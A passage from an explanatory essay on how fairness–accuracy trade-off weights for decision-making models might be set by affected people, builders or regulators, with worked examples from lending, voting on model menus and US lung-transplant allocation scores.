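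Rawls's claim was about what people ought to choose under conditions that no laboratory can create, so the students could also be wrong. A popular rate may reflect prejudice against the group that a model serves worst, or a failure to imagine what that group's losses are like. Chen, who favours learning fairness from the people affected, accepts that designers should sometimes leave out irrational or biased judgments. But designers then need a standard from outside the survey for deciding which judgments to leave out.

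The wording of the question also matters. As shown earlier, a rate that sounds modest can put a very large weight on each worst-off person, and many people who accept the rate might reject the weight. An analyst should ask the question both ways and, if a person's answers conflict, let them reconsider rather than average the two.

Answers that survive this kind of checking are still valuable. Rawls pointed out that people who balance several principles often have no further argument for their exact weights. If arguments leave a range of weights open, as they may between 5 and 20, it seems better to choose within it using the considered views of the people who will live with the result than a programmer's habits.

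### Builders and the people they judge

Hertweck and colleagues propose a procedure for bringing these views into the design of a model. The people involved answer six questions, about:

1. what benefits the organisation making the decisions;
2. what benefits or harms the people it judges;
3. which groups to compare;
4. which members of those groups have equal claims;
5. what a just distribution looks like;
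6. how much fairness to pursue when it conflicts with the organisation's benefit.

In Hertweck and colleagues' lending example, the bank answers the first question, and experts or representatives of the applicants answer the next four. The representatives decide that only people who would repay their loans have a claim to benefit, and that the bank should help whichever sex fares worse among them. The fairness score therefore excludes people who would default, although default is the most harmful outcome in the example. Such choices can easily matter more than the rate.

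The two sides then look at the curve together. Hertweck and colleagues tested 40,804 decision rules and found 35 on the frontier. They think the two sides might settle on one of three neighbouring points among the few that would be profitable for the bank. Moving further towards the bank's preferred end would make the rule much less fair to applicants for a small gain in profit.

They admit that they have no principled way to choose the trade-off, and that the last step only expresses how strongly the people consulted care about fairness and about lost utility, so it matters a great deal who is consulted. The bank can reject any point that loses money, while an applicant who needs a loan may have no other lender. A compromise between the two may therefore reflect their bargaining power more than their views about fairness.

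A builder who sets the rate alone has a conflict of interest whenever a lower average loss means more profit. Even well-meaning officials may see a model differently from the people it affects. Rigobon gives the example of programmes that pay cash to poor families on certain conditions. Algorithms can target these payments more accurately than human officials, but researchers found inequalities between groups under both methods. Policymakers may be pleased that more people in need get help, while the people in need might prefer a fairer method that reaches fewer of them.

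Letting the affected people vote raises another problem. A tenth of the population is worst off under every model on the menu, and the losses are as follows.

| Model | Loss of each person in the worst-off tenth | Loss of each other person |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.067 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.26 | 0.193 |

If people know their own group and vote in their own interest, 90% vote for X and 10% vote for Z. Nobody votes for Y, although it is the best choice for anyone with a rate between 0.2 and 2. The vote measures group sizes, not how much people think the worst-off should count.

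A veil of ignorance would help, but Rigobon notes that people in a dataset already know something about themselves, for example that they are applying for a high-interest loan. They may also know from experience whether banks usually turn them down. An analyst could instead ask people outside the dataset, who would be more impartial but might understand the harm less well.

However the designer chooses the panel, its members will probably have different rates. Suppose three people have rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 10. Their mean rate is about 3.5, which selects Z, but only one of the three wants Z. The median rate is 0.5, which selects Y, and Y beats each of the other models by two votes to one. On a convex frontier, the model chosen by the person with the median rate can't lose a majority vote against any other model if everyone has a constant rate and votes according to it. The median is also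 much harder to manipulate than the mean, which one person can make infinite by claiming an infinite rate.

### Regulators and public weights

If a company's interests conflict with those of the people it judges, a public body could set the rate or a limit instead. In Resolve Magazine's *Fairer Trade-offs* (2023), the engineer Luis Nunes Vicente, who computes trade-off curves with Suyun Liu, suggests that decision-makers could choose a point on the curve according to the "desired or legally required" level of fairness. A legal requirement is a cap fixed in advance, with the advantages and drawbacks described earlier.

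A policymaker can also influence the choice through the data. Liang and colleagues study a policymaker who cares about fairness and a builder who cares only about accuracy. The policymaker controls what information the builder receives, for example by merging categories or adding noise. Under fairly weak conditions, this control lets the policymaker get the same outcome as choosing the model directly.

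For example, the policymaker could work out what its preferred model would decide for each patient and give the builder only that decision. The builder will follow it as long as doing so is more accurate than ignoring or reversing it. Banning a sensitive input can work much worse. Liang and colleagues prove that if the other permitted inputs are group-balanced, in the sense described earlier, excluding group identity makes every policymaker in their model worse off, however they weigh fairness against accuracy.

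A regulator could also act on Rigobon's view that higher stakes call for more weight on the worst-off. It could fix one tilt parameter and require companies to measure loss on a common scale of harm, rather than choose a separate rate for every product. The weight would then rise automatically with the stakes, but companies would have a strong incentive to understate the harm.

Public bodies already set weights like these. Michaeli notes that the United Nations has used a geometric mean to calculate its Human Development Index since 2010. The index combines a country's scores for health, education and income, so the geometric mean gives extra weight to the country's weakest area, not to its worst-off people.

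Organ allocation is a closer parallel. In 2005, the network that allocates donated organs in the United States began ranking lung patients by a score equivalent to P − 2W. W is the number of days a patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, and P is the number during the first year after one. The gain from a transplant is P − W, and subtracting W a second time gives priority to patients who are closer to death.

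| Patient | W | P | Gain P − W | Score P − 2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 340 | **190** | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 180 | 150 | **120** |
| 3 | **10** | 20 | 10 | 0 |

A utilitarian who counts days of life in that year gives the lungs to Patient 1, who would gain the most. Someone who gives absolute priority to the sickest chooses Patient 3, who would gain only ten days. The network's formula selects Patient 2.

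In 2023 the network replaced this formula with a broader score, in which urgency and survival after a transplant each count for a quarter. The other half depends on factors such as a patient's age, blood type and distance from the donor. The network puts proposed policies out for public comment, so patients and doctors can object to a weight before it takes effect. People who favor different weights may still choose the same patient. In the example, any weight on W between about 1.3 and 8 would give the lungs to Patient 2.
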